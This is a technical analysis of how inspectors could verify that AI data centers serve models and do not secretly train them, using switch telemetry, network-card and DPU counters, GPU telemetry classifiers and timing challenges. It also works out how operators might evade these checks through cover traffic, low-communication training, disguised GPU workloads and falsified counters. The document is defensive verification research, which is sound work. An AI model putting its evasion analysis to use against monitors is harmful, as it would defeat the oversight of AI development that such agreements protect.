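With in-band network telemetry, switches write their measurements into the packets they forward. *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines a version for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The first device on the path adds a short header listing the measurements to collect. Each participating switch adds an entry, and the last device removes the entries and can send them to a collector.

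An entry can identify the switch and the ports through which the packet entered and left. It can also give the arrival time, the delay inside the switch in nanoseconds, the length of the queue at the outgoing port, and how full the switch's shared buffer was. These fields take up 28 bytes in their short form. On a path from a leaf to a spine and down to another leaf, the total is

8 bytes for the header + 3 × 28 bytes = 92 bytes.

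The telemetry would add about 2.2% to the size of a 4,096-byte packet but 37% to a 250-byte one. The enlarged packets can exceed the network's size limit or change how switches spread traffic across paths. Operators can reduce the overhead by adding telemetry to only some packets, which should be chosen at random or by the inspectors.

The record can be incomplete. If a packet has no room for another entry, the switch adds nothing and sets an overflow flag. A switch that doesn't support the system forwards the packet without adding anything, and one that can't measure a particular value fills the field with a code for "missing". Queue lengths and buffer levels don't have fixed units, so inspectors would need to know how each switch model counts them.

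Telemetry on ordinary packets also gives no information about links that those packets don't use. *NTP-INT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sends special probe packets along chosen paths. It predicts which switches will be busy and probes those more often, which halved the control overhead in simulations. Inspectors would probably want to change this rule, because an operator is most likely to make a false declaration about switches that are supposed to be quiet.

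Probes can also reveal bursts from other jobs. Packets waiting for the same port can share a queue, so a burst from one job can delay a probe sent as part of another. The delay wouldn't identify the job that caused it, but inspectors could compare it with the traffic the operator declared for that port.

The amount of raw data differs enormously between the four instruments. The following table assumes that all 256 server-facing ports in the pod are full all day, in one direction, with 4,096-byte packets:

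| Instrument | Raw data per day | Finest detail in time | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port counters, read every second | 0.7 gigabytes | One second | Addresses and everything between readings |
| sFlow, one packet in 32,768 | 2.1 terabytes | Milliseconds, but with few samples | Short bursts and the sizes of individual flows |
| Mirroring, 128 bytes per packet | 35 petabytes | Individual packets | Most contents, and copies that an overloaded port drops |
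| In-band telemetry, 92 bytes per packet | 25 petabytes | Individual packets, with delays in nanoseconds | Switches that don't take part and links without marked packets |

### Choosing between leaf and spine

By the nesting rule, inspectors who can read every leaf port don't need readings from the spine to measure its traffic. They can also calculate how much turns around at each leaf:

local traffic = bytes received from servers − bytes sent to spines.

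Leaf readings are also easier to attribute, because each server-facing port belongs to a known server and, in DeepSeek's layout, to a particular GPU.

Tapping the spine isn't necessarily cheaper than tapping the leaves, even though the spine has fewer switches (eight compared with 16 leaves on SAKURAONE). In a network built to carry all the servers' traffic at full speed, the links between leaves and spines need as much total capacity as the links to the servers. In a pod with 256 links of each kind, inspectors would need to tap 256 links at either level.

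What inspectors can learn at the spine depends on how the switches choose paths. Conventional Ethernet assigns each flow to one path, so one link might carry all of a covert flow and the next link none of it. Spectrum-X switches choose a path for every packet and spread the load almost evenly across a leaf's uplinks, so inspectors who tapped one uplink could estimate the total for all of them. But each spine switch then carries only part of each flow, and inspectors would need records from all the spines to recover a flow's size. Khashab and colleagues treat uneven load across uplinks as a sign of a fault or wrong setting, and inspectors could also use it to look for traffic that bypasses the normal routing.

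With DeepSeek's layout, most serving traffic stays below the spine, so gradients moving between pods would stand out at the spine switches. Inspectors could therefore get good evidence from the spine if an agreement is aimed at very large training runs, but they would need to read the leaf switches if it also covers runs within a pod.

That assumes the operator places its serving units compactly. Nvidia designed Spectrum-X so that a job should run equally well wherever its servers are, which removes much of the reason for compact placement. Inspectors should ask for the serving layout before deciding what spine traffic is normal.

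Inspectors watching leaf or spine switches can't see a job that fits inside one server. In the SAKURAONE project, such jobs made up 77% of all jobs but only 1.8% of GPU time. But small jobs can still be important. In a benchmark on the same cluster, one server with eight GPUs fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA in 28 minutes.

### What a forgery at the switches would have to reproduce

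With slow port counters, inspectors can check only whether the volume fits the declared work. sFlow lets them check who is communicating as well, and mirrored packets add flow sizes and rhythm. In-band telemetry adds the effects on queues. An operator who passed off a training run as serving would have to satisfy all the checks that the instruments allow:

- The volume must fit the type of serving that the operator declared. Independent copies of a model send only about 20 kilobytes a second per GPU in the earlier estimate, leaving no room for 1.9 gigabytes of gradients. If the operator declared DeepSeek-style decoding instead, at about 21 gigabytes a second per GPU, the readings could be too low. The GPUs would have to send roughly 19 gigabytes a second of other traffic, though training a mixture-of-experts model would supply some of it.
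- The pairs of servers must make sense, and so must the balance of traffic between the two directions. Training pairs usually stay fixed for the whole run, while cache transfers should shift between servers as requests go to whichever machines have room.
- The flow sizes must match the prompts. Inspectors who know the prompt lengths can predict the sizes of the cache transfers. A gradient exchange has the same set of sizes at every step, because the model doesn't change size.
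- The rhythm must look like serving. Decoding repeats with every token, typically every 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the load rises and falls with demand. Training also has a regular step, which lasted 667 milliseconds when Khashab and colleagues trained a DeepSeek-V3 model on 16 servers. When they flooded the network with traffic from 16 other servers, the step took 668 milliseconds. Cover traffic from neighboring machines would therefore have done almost nothing to disguise the rhythm on that network. The operator would have to change the timing of the training traffic itself, for example by sending at a constant rate.
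- The queues must fit the traffic. Dummy packets take up the same links and buffers as real ones, and on conventional Ethernet they can slow the hidden job badly. In the same experiment, the flood lengthened the training step there from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. Inspectors could look for the resulting delays in the telemetry. On Spectrum-X they would have less to find, since its switches keep queues short by moving packets to emptier paths within a fraction of a microsecond.

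## Reading network cards and accelerators inside the server

Switch readings show how much data each server sends and where it goes, but not what the server is computing. Inside the server, inspectors can read the network cards, which count some things that a switch doesn't, and the accelerators, whose power and memory readings reflect the computation itself. These readings are more direct evidence of training or serving, but they depend more on hardware and software that the operator controls.

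### What a network card counts

A network card counts traffic at several places, and inspectors need to know which one a number comes from. The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* page groups the counters on one family of Nvidia cards into those kept by the driver software, those for the virtual port that a machine uses, and those for the physical port.

AI clusters move much of their data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system. The driver's software never handles this traffic, so its counters leave it out. Inspectors who received only a server's ordinary network statistics could see almost no traffic from a card running at full speed.

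Haddad's *RDMA/mlx5*, a change to the Linux driver for these cards, added optional counters for all the RDMA bytes and packets that a link sends and receives. Someone has to switch the counters on. The byte and packet counts for each direction reset when someone switches both of them off, so inspectors would also want a log of when that happened.

The driver can also count particular operations. Debian's *counters.c*, a driver source file, lists counters for read requests, atomic requests (which read and change a value in one step) and several kinds of transmission error. A read request means another machine is fetching data from this one's memory. If the operator's serving software fetches cached prompts this way, the number of read requests should rise and fall with the number of prompts. But programmers can choose other operations for the same job, so these counts are better for checking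 a declaration about the software than for identifying training.

Other counters record congestion. When a switch's queue grows too long, the switch marks some of the packets. The receiving NIC counts the marked packets and sends notifications back, and the sending NIC counts the notifications and slows down. On conventional Ethernet, cover traffic that competes with a real job for the same links would tend to raise all these counts. Ordinary congestion would raise them too, so inspectors would need to know each cluster's normal counts.

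Software can also assign individual RDMA connections their own counters, but connections that share a set of counters produce only a combined total. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Documentation v2.5.4 (2023 LTS U5)*, the RDMA counters can be read only through the host's file system. An operator with full control of the host could therefore change the numbers before inspectors received them.

### Cards with their own processors

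A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and memory. It runs software separately from the host, so it can measure or limit traffic without the host's cooperation. Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU has a 64-core processor and an 800-gigabit network connection.

Most of an AI server's traffic doesn't pass through this connection. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each compute tray has one 800-gigabit path through the DPU for north-south traffic and four 1,600-gigabit paths through other NICs for east-west traffic, so the DPU handles only about 11% of the tray's total capacity. To cover the rest, Nvidia connects the DPU directly to the other NICs in a system called BlueField Astra. The DPU sets the NICs' rules and collects their readings, and the NICs apply the rules to the traffic. Nvidia says this is the first time a DPU has controlled all of a server's network traffic.

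The north-south path would be useful to inspectors even without Astra. According to *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025), a presentation on one of Nvidia's network cards, serving exchanges a lot of data with the outside world and training exchanges little. At the border, inspectors couldn't tell whether 26 GPUs or 256 had produced a pod's answers. With a DPU in every server, they could see which servers sent answers and which stayed quiet for weeks. Storage traffic uses the same path in Nvidia's design, so inspectors would have to count it separately.

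Nvidia built these controls to protect a cloud company from its customers. A customer who rents the whole server can't change the DPU's settings or readings, but the cloud company can. If inspectors suspect a customer and trust the cloud company, the DPU already gives them readings independent of the customer. If they are inspecting the cloud company itself, they would need control of the DPU's software and management port, and would still have to trust the vendor's hardware.

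Inspectors could also put a DPU on the cable between a server and its switch, where it would work much like the active taps discussed earlier. AMD describes this arrangement for its Pensando Salina card. The card then takes only power from the host and needs no driver there, and administrators manage it over the network.

A DPU can enforce a bandwidth limit as well as measure traffic, and the limit applies continuously, even if inspectors rarely read the counters. A limit on a server's total traffic would often be too crude, because servers that share one copy of a model may need to exchange a lot of data. But DPU software can sort traffic by address, so inspectors could allow heavy traffic within a declared serving group and restrict traffic between groups.

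### A test on two servers

The clearest test of NIC readings so far is the small one by Sarbakysh and Moskvin mentioned at the start. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs (Nvidia chips from 2020), joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The servers had no NVLink and didn't use RDMA between them. A monitoring program on each server recorded the bytes and packets sent over the network, plus the data GPUs exchanged within the server. It exported readings every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly used five-minute averages.

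For training, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They split each model's parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. For serving, they generated text, 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and five-second videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training | About 1 GB/s in one run and 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
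| Text serving | About 10 kB/s |
| Image serving | Up to 700 kB/s |
| Video serving | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Training therefore sent about 100,000 times as much data as text serving, and at least 1,400 times as much as image serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for sustained traffic above 1 megabyte a second and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Both kinds of training far exceeded both thresholds.

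The 10 kilobytes a second for text probably consisted mainly of requests and answers, because the whole text model ran on one server according to the methods section. One caption, however, describes the serving as distributed. The test didn't include a model spread over many servers or the transfer of cached prompts between machines. DeepSeek's style of decoding sends roughly 21 gigabytes a second per GPU, about 21,000 times the 1-megabyte limit, so inspectors could apply that limit only between groups of servers that each hold a complete copy of the model.

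The limit would also be tight for ordinary answers. The image test ran at one request every two seconds, so doubling the rate would probably have pushed the peaks above 1 megabyte a second. Even at the tested rate, an hour of continuous traffic at the peak of 700 kilobytes a second would total 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alert. For text, the earlier border estimate assumes that a busy decoding server produces about 14,800 tokens a second, or 3.7 megabytes a second at 250 bytes per token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits a second, which the operator could negotiate upward by showing that it needs more to serve its users. Inspectors would probably have to tie the limit to the number of tokens or images that each server produces.

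Loading a model also exceeded the limit. The researchers suggest either making an exception for rare bursts or having a server that the inspectors trust check the weights before passing them to the cluster.

### Training that rarely communicates

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to get a training run past their own monitor. They used DiLoCo and set the copies to synchronize only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The readings went from a steady 2 gigabytes a second to bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, with almost nothing in between.

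The monitor still flagged the DiLoCo run, because each burst was at least 150 times the alert level. The run's total traffic would also have revealed it. At 2 gigabytes a second, the ordinary run would have taken about 5,000 seconds to send 10 terabytes. If the DiLoCo run took equally long, it averaged 20 megabytes a second, or 20 times the alert level.

This is good evidence that a hundredfold cut in traffic isn't enough to hide training among independent copies of a small model. Hiding it would be easier where legitimate traffic is heavy. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, synchronizing every 500 steps would cut each copy's average traffic to about 540 megabytes a second. That would stand out against 10 kilobytes a second, but it is under 2% of the 31 gigabytes a second of cached prompts that a pod might legitimately send. Inspectors would then have to look for the regular two-way bursts instead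 of judging by total traffic. Newer methods may also reduce the traffic further, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo.

The researchers acknowledge that four GPUs are a poor stand-in for a data center and that they did not test a production serving system. A program that checks the current rate every 15 seconds can miss a short burst, although the hourly total would still include it. The monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe bus, so it would have missed traffic on a management network. On a cluster that uses RDMA, the program would also need to read the RDMA counters.

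The most serious weakness is that the monitor was ordinary software on a machine the operator would control. The researchers say that falsifying its readings would be trivial. They estimate that an engineering team could install such a monitor in a couple of person-weeks, which makes it a reasonable first step between parties who already trust each other somewhat. Where there is less trust, inspectors could apply the same thresholds to readings from a tap or from a DPU they control.

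### Counters on the accelerator

An accelerator reports its own condition while it runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether these reports can distinguish training from other work. It uses nine counters that recent Nvidia GPUs provide, read once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over PCIe. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the GPU, and they don't reveal the model's weights, the training data or a customer's messages.

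The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised what the GPU was doing.

Their software divides the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree puts the window through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes on its class.

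The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It was still over 99% accurate on undisguised work from a GPU model left out of its training data.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3% is a problem at the scale of a data center. A pod of 256 GPUs produces 737,280 separate 30-second windows a day, so a pod that only served could cause about 22,600 false alarms daily. If 1% of all windows came from training, the share of flagged windows that really were training would be

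(0.01 × 0.989) ÷ (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0306) ≈ 25%.

Inspectors could require a higher probability before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more training. They could also look for GPUs that the classifier flags hour after hour. That would remove scattered errors but not repeated errors caused by one unusual but legitimate program.

Rahman and Tajdari attribute much of the classifier's success to the energy that training needs. Serving a model needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes tokens to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading it. But a GPU that reads three times as many tokens does about the same amount of work as one that trains, so high power use alone doesn't show that a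 GPU is training. Inspectors would also need to know how many tokens it processed.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic isn't enough to identify training either. The researchers tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one H100 model, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Reading prompts looked particularly similar to training. The classifier therefore relies on how the measurements change over time.

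This approach reads the counters once a second, so it can't follow a cycle shorter than two seconds. It would show the 10-second steps in the DeepSeek-R1 example, but the 667-millisecond steps in Nvidia's network experiment would blur together. Faster readings might help, but Rahman and Tajdari haven't tested them.

### How often the classifier caught disguised training

To test the classifier against an operator who cheats, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defense. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how often these worked, and retrained the classifier. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. For the main test, they retrained the classifier without one family and measured how often it detected that family.

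| Disguised training | Share detected |
|---|---|
| On several GPUs, family left out of the classifier's training data | 99.6–100% |
| On one GPU, family left out | 59–100%, with an average of about 94% |
| By an evader who knew the previous classifier, before retraining | 6–100% |
| By an evader who knew the previous classifier, family left out after retraining | 43–87% |
| Any family included in the classifier's training data | 100% |

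The results for several GPUs are very good, and they are the most relevant to a large covert run. Rahman and Tajdari think that training on several GPUs is harder to hide because the GPUs have to coordinate, which leaves traces on each of them. But these tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, so they don't show how the classifier would perform on thousands of GPUs in different racks.

An evader who had studied the classifier did much better. Detection was 43% for LoRA and 87% for training all of a model's parameters, after the researchers had retrained the classifier on other disguises from the same round. Before that retraining, detection fell as low as 6%, so an operator with a copy of the current classifier could have a real advantage until the inspectors updated it.

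Inspectors can reduce this advantage by keeping old readings. At four bytes per reading, nine counters on 256 GPUs produce only about 0.8 gigabytes a day. A classifier trained next year could analyze this year's records, so a disguise would have to fool future classifiers as well as the present one.

Even a 43% detection rate could be enough to catch a run that lasts months, if the misses were spread evenly. Each GPU produces 2,880 windows a day, of which the classifier would flag about 1,240, compared with about 88 on an honest machine. But 43% is an average, and the classifier might almost always miss one version of the disguise. An operator who could find out which version that was would use it.

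The honest workloads in Rahman and Tajdari's test also left out serving many users at once, which is the main thing inspectors would expect a declared serving cluster to do. The test covered only Nvidia GPUs, and all the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. An operator able to write its own low-level GPU programs might disguise its work better.

All of these rates assume that the operator can't alter the counters. To guarantee this, a data center would need a protected way to read them, signatures that prevent readings from being substituted or replayed, and a way to confirm that the monitoring software is the agreed version. The researchers compared the GPU power counter in one desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket and found that the counter tracked changes in power well. That confirms the accuracy of an unaltered counter, but an operator who controls the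 software could still report a different number.

### Testing a GPU without trusting its counters

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the operator may have altered both the host and the GPU. They point out that today's GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed log of their use, and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. So they send the GPU a problem and measure how long it takes to return the right answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

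They tested four kinds of problem:

- A search for an input whose hash falls below a chosen value. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. The time varies a lot by luck, so inspectors need many results.
- A chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't shorten the chain, so its duration is much more predictable.
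- Multiplication of large matrices, which uses the same specialized circuits as most AI work.
- A calculation on a large block of random data that the GPU has to keep in its own memory. If the operator moves the data elsewhere to make room, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, which takes longer.

Inspectors can check the matrix answers with far less computation than the GPU needs to produce them. To check whether C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B, they pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying the matrices directly takes about 2n³ operations, while each check takes about 6n². Monfared and colleagues use five checks and matrices with n = 32,768, so checking takes roughly 1/2,200 as many operations as multiplying. With random vectors of zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it passes all five at most 1 time in 32. The checks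 also have to allow for small rounding errors.

The researchers ran language models on the same GPU while it solved the problems. This delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest separation. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, the GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer to answer when the data was outside its memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that part of the data had to move, which caused a detectable delay.

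None of this distinguishes training from serving, since either would delay the answers. The continuous problems also take computing time and power from honest work. The memory test uses almost no power and barely slows the GPU, but its data would fill three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory, which an operator couldn't spare on a GPU that serves a large model.

The memory test would suit GPUs that the operator declares idle, such as the 230 that the border readings couldn't account for. Inspectors could fill most of the memory on those GPUs and challenge them at random times. Monfared and colleagues can recognize a GPU's model from its characteristic rounding errors, but they can't tell two GPUs of the same model apart. Inspectors would therefore need to challenge all the supposedly idle GPUs at once, so that one couldn't respond in place of another.

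The method isn't ready for that use because Monfared and colleagues haven't set a formal limit for how late an answer may be or reported rates of false alarms and missed detections. Rahman and Tajdari can tell what kind of work a GPU is doing if its counters are accurate, while Monfared and colleagues look for signs that it is busy even if its counters give false readings.

### Why network padding barely changes these readings

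An operator can create dummy packets without running calculations on the accelerator. The server's main processor can fill a block of memory with random bytes for the NIC to send. The NIC's byte and packet counts would include all the dummy traffic, and the congestion counts might rise too. The accelerator would continue its training steps with almost the same power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use as before.

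Of the nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's test, only the two for PCIe directly measure data entering or leaving the GPU. Even these wouldn't change if the dummy bytes came from the server's main memory. If the bytes came from the GPU's memory, the PCIe counters would rise noticeably, but the other seven would hardly change. In the comparison with DeepSeek-style decoding, a covert run might need about 19 gigabytes a second of dummy traffic per GPU. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its own memory, so sending this traffic would use around 0.6% of that.

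Padding can affect the accelerator by slowing the network. If dummy packets delay the gradients, the GPUs wait longer between steps, and their power use may dip for longer. The readings then differ from those of an undisturbed training run, but they don't look like serving. Low-communication training could change the readings more because it removes many of the pauses for synchronization, but each GPU still has to run the backward pass.

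The operator could make the accelerator's readings look like serving only by changing the computation itself, which would take time or capacity away from training.

### NVLink counters inside copper racks

Counting NVLink traffic would fill part of the blind spot inside copper racks such as the NVL72. Rahman and Tajdari mention NVLink throughput as another reading available from Nvidia's management software, but it isn't among their nine counters. They still say their classifier learned to recognize NVLink exchanges typical of training. It must have done so through the effects of those exchanges on other readings, such as power and processor activity.

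Total NVLink traffic would be a poor test for training. If the Llama3-70B job described earlier ran entirely inside one rack, gradients would make up 2.3% of the total, and nearly all the rest would be tensor-parallel traffic.

Timing could reveal more. Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs trains nine copies of a model with 70 billion parameters, with each copy spread over eight GPUs. Each GPU holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients in a 16-bit format. With the ring method, it sends

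2 × (9 − 1) ÷ 9 × 17.5 gigabytes ≈ 31 gigabytes

per step. NVLink's 1.8 terabytes a second covers both directions, so the GPU can send about 0.9 terabytes a second and would need roughly 35 milliseconds. A reading once a second would mix this burst with the tensor-parallel traffic around it. Readings every 10 milliseconds would give inspectors a few points within each burst, and they could check whether it recurs at every training step.

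Inspectors could learn little from the counters about which GPUs are communicating with each other. When a GPU in an NVL72 spreads its traffic over all 18 switch chips, the counts on its links look alike whichever GPU is at the other end. Inspectors could still check whether a GPU sends about as much data as it receives, as it would in a gradient exchange, but tensor-parallel serving is balanced too, so equal traffic wouldn't prove that the GPU is being used for training.

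NVLink counters are most useful when the operator declares that each GPU serves a small model by itself. The links should then carry almost no traffic after the models have loaded. Transfers of tens of gigabytes at regular intervals would contradict the declaration. If the counters are accurate, steady readings near zero would rule out a training run that exchanges gradients between GPUs over NVLink. Inspectors would have little to check the counters against, since the same vendor makes the chips at both ends of each link.

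## Working out what convincing cover traffic would cost at each point

An operator can add dummy bytes to a link but can't remove the bytes that a training run needs. If the run sends T bytes a second past a vantage point and the operator adds P bytes a second of padding, inspectors measure T + P. Suppose the declared serving would send between L and H bytes a second. If T is below L, the operator can make up the difference with padding. If T is above H, padding only moves the reading further out of range, so the operator has to reduce T, usually by slowing the training, or must have declared a heavier kind of serving in advance so that H is high enough.

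At the border, training traffic falls below L because training sends almost nothing to the outside world. Between copies of a model, training traffic is far above H if the operator has declared that the copies serve independently. A similar rule applies to the accelerators, except that it concerns work instead of bytes. The operator can add real serving work to a GPU that is training, but the GPU still has to compute the gradients.

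A disguise can cost the operator in four ways:

- Dummy traffic takes up bandwidth, and on a crowded network it can delay the real traffic too.
- Real serving work takes GPU time away from training. If it takes a share d of the time, the run lasts 1/(1 − d) times as long.
- Sending less data between copies can slow the training. If each step takes k times as long, so does the run.
- Records from different points have to agree with one another. This costs engineering effort more than GPU time, so it is hard to put a number on, and a longer run gives inspectors more days on which to find a mismatch.

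### Eight pods training one model

Take eight pods of 256 GPUs, or 2,048 in all, as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Each pod holds one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and the copies combine their 1.34-terabyte gradients every 10 seconds. In a ring all-reduce, each pod sends

2 × 7/8 × 1.34 terabytes ≈ 2.35 terabytes

per step. That is about 235 gigabytes a second, or 1.9 terabits. (The earlier figure of 134 gigabytes a second counted each gradient only once.) The same pod would send its customers about 0.77 gigabits a second if it were serving at full capacity, so training sends about 2,400 times as much.

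This ratio combines the gradient size and step time from Sarbakysh and Moskvin with the serving output from Cankaya. Neither source calculates it, and it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Training traffic per pod | Serving output per pod | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 2,400 |
| Steps of 30 seconds | 0.63 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 810 |
| Gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 | 0.94 Tb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 1,200 |
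| Ten tokens per message | 1.9 Tb/s | 0.09 Gb/s | 21,000 |
| Uncompressed images instead of text | 1.9 Tb/s | 3.7 Gb/s | 510 |
| Longer steps, 8-bit gradients and images together | 0.31 Tb/s | 3.7 Gb/s | 85 |
| Gradient exchange once every 500 steps | 3.8 Gb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 5 |

Scher and Thiergart analyzed a different case, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained in groups of 128 GPUs. They estimate 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes a second for serving, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Their ratio is much larger mainly because they count only the tokens, at 17 bits each, and leave out the labels that a streaming service adds.

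Training traffic comes close to serving traffic only in the last row of the table. An operator who exchanges gradients at every step can't pass the traffic off as coming from independent copies of a model, whatever the other assumptions. Exchanging them rarely might come close, so most of the uncertainty about cost at the switches comes from not knowing how well low-communication training works on large models.

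Bandwidth is less of a constraint. In the configuration Cankaya describes, each pod has 256 links of 400 gigabits a second to the rest of the cluster, or about 102 terabits a second in each direction. The gradients use under 2% of that, so the operator would have plenty of room for padding on links it already owns.

### The border, with and without reruns

If inspectors have only flow records, the operator needs to send about 8 × 0.77 = 6.2 gigabits a second of plausible traffic out of the building. That is 67 terabytes a day, but it fills only about 6% of one 100-gigabit link. Ordinary server processors can generate this traffic, so it takes no GPU time and doesn't slow the training.

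The price rises sharply if inspectors can rerun a random sample of committed contents, because the operator then has to compute nearly every answer it declares. Let c be the share of the cluster's serving capacity that the declared answers would need. Computing them uses at least a share c of the GPU time. At most 1 − c is left for training, and the run takes at least 1/(1 − c) times as long:

- at c = 0.5, twice as long;
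- at c = 0.9, ten times as long, so a run of 30 days would take 300;
- at c = 0.99, a hundred times as long.

At c = 0.9, the time left is equivalent to about 205 GPUs, less than one pod. A run that small might fit inside a single pod and send no gradients between pods. Inspectors at the spine would then see nothing unusual, but inspection at the border would still have limited how much the operator could train.

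The bound depends on an accurate figure for capacity. Suppose the operator's software can serve 25% more tokens than the operator declares. Work declared as 90% of capacity then takes 72% of the time, and the 30-day run needs 107 days instead of 300. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring the best throughput they can get from the same model on the same hardware. But their software may be slower than the operator's, so they should add a margin.

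The bound is also weak if the operator declares little work. This can be innocent, since demand falls at night and companies keep machines in reserve. An agreement could require operators to switch off idle machines or let inspectors test them. Otherwise, data centers with few customers will have the most room for covert training.

For an operator with real customers, serving also pays for itself. With c = 0.9, the eight pods would bring in $720,000 a day, based on Cankaya's estimate of $100,000 a day per pod. Such an operator mostly loses time to the disguise. An operator that has to invent the requests earns nothing for the same GPU work.

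Inspectors watching the storage network are easy to fool if they look only at volume, because checkpoints hardly stand out from normal traffic. If they match every file to a declared model or dataset, the operator can't save the covert model there. Going by Meta's failure records, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have a hardware failure about once a day. The other seven pods would still hold the weights, so a typical failure would delay the run only by the time needed to copy them. A fault that stopped all eight pods could destroy the run. That is a serious risk for the operator, but inspectors can't rely on it to slow the run steadily.

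### Switches and network cards under a traffic ceiling

At the switches and NICs, inspectors can set a ceiling on how much each pod may send to other pods. The equipment could enforce it as a hard limit, or inspectors could treat it as a threshold for raising an alarm. A covert run has to stay below the ceiling in both cases. If each exchange sends D bytes, the ceiling is B bytes a second, and ordinary training would need an exchange every t seconds, the slowdown is

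k = D ÷ (B × t),

or no slowdown if the result is below 1. This favors the operator, because it assumes that the GPUs can keep computing while data is in transit, and that exchanging gradients less often doesn't make the training less effective.

The table applies the formula to the eight pods. Its last column comes from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that an operator could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, for a total reduction of 10,000-fold.

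| Ceiling per pod | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps | 10,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 GB/s, if pods may fetch caches from one another | 7.6 times slower | No slowdown | No slowdown |
| 96 MB/s, the streamed text output | 2,400 times | 4.9 times | No slowdown |
| 1 MB/s, roughly the bare tokens | 235,000 times | 470 times | 23 times |
| 250 KB/s, Scher and Thiergart's example for twice as many GPUs | 940,000 times | 1,900 times | 94 times |

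The 10,000-fold reduction is a pessimistic guess about what training methods can do. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the results of separate experiments, and the compression result came from fine-tuning, which may tolerate lossy compression better than pretraining does. They also report that exchanging gradients only once every 500 steps worked less well on a 1.1-billion-parameter model than on a 150-million-parameter one. A ceiling that still slows training 23-fold under this assumption, stretching the 30-day run to almost two years, is therefore fairly safe.

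A ceiling that low would be awkward for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart suggest 125 kilobytes a second for 128 GPUs, based on a model that reads about 310 prompt tokens a second per GPU. DeepSeek's prefill servers read about 9,200 per GPU. At 17 bits a token, the prompts for one of the eight pods would need about 940 kilobytes a second, nearly four times the 250 allowed under the suggested ceiling. The lowest practical ceiling for this kind of service is therefore about 1 megabyte a second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as a hard limit. Even then, the operator could send only bare tokens across the pod's boundary and would have to add the message labels outside it.

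Sarbakysh and Moskvin recognize that an operator could accept the ceiling and train for longer. They don't consider this a major concern, because a reasonable limit would make training about 100 times slower. At 1 megabyte a second, that estimate holds if the operator exchanges gradients every 500 steps, but not if the 10,000-fold reduction proves possible. Inspectors would therefore have to revise the ceiling as methods improve.

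An operator could also split a single model across pods and send activations between them. Scher and Thiergart considered 128 groups of 128 GPUs, each group limited to 125 kilobytes a second. Together they could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, while Meta's training run for Llama processed about 2.6 million. Splitting the model this way would slow training far more than exchanging gradients rarely.

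Low bandwidth ceilings need an exception for loading models. At 1 megabyte a second, loading 1.34 terabytes of weights would take over 15 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A covert run that used these full-speed periods to exchange gradients would have to train for 17,280 steps between exchanges, about 35 times as many as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. The exception would therefore help a covert run little, provided inspectors limit the data transferred in each period to the size of the declared model.

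The ceiling is higher if the operator has declared heavy traffic. With cache transfers between pods, it could be as high as 31 gigabytes a second. An operator could stay below that by exchanging gradients every eight steps, then pad the traffic up to the ceiling. But to justify 31 gigabytes a second of cache traffic, the operator has to send each pod about 442,000 prompt tokens a second. If inspectors can rerun those prompts, the operator also has to use GPU time to process them.

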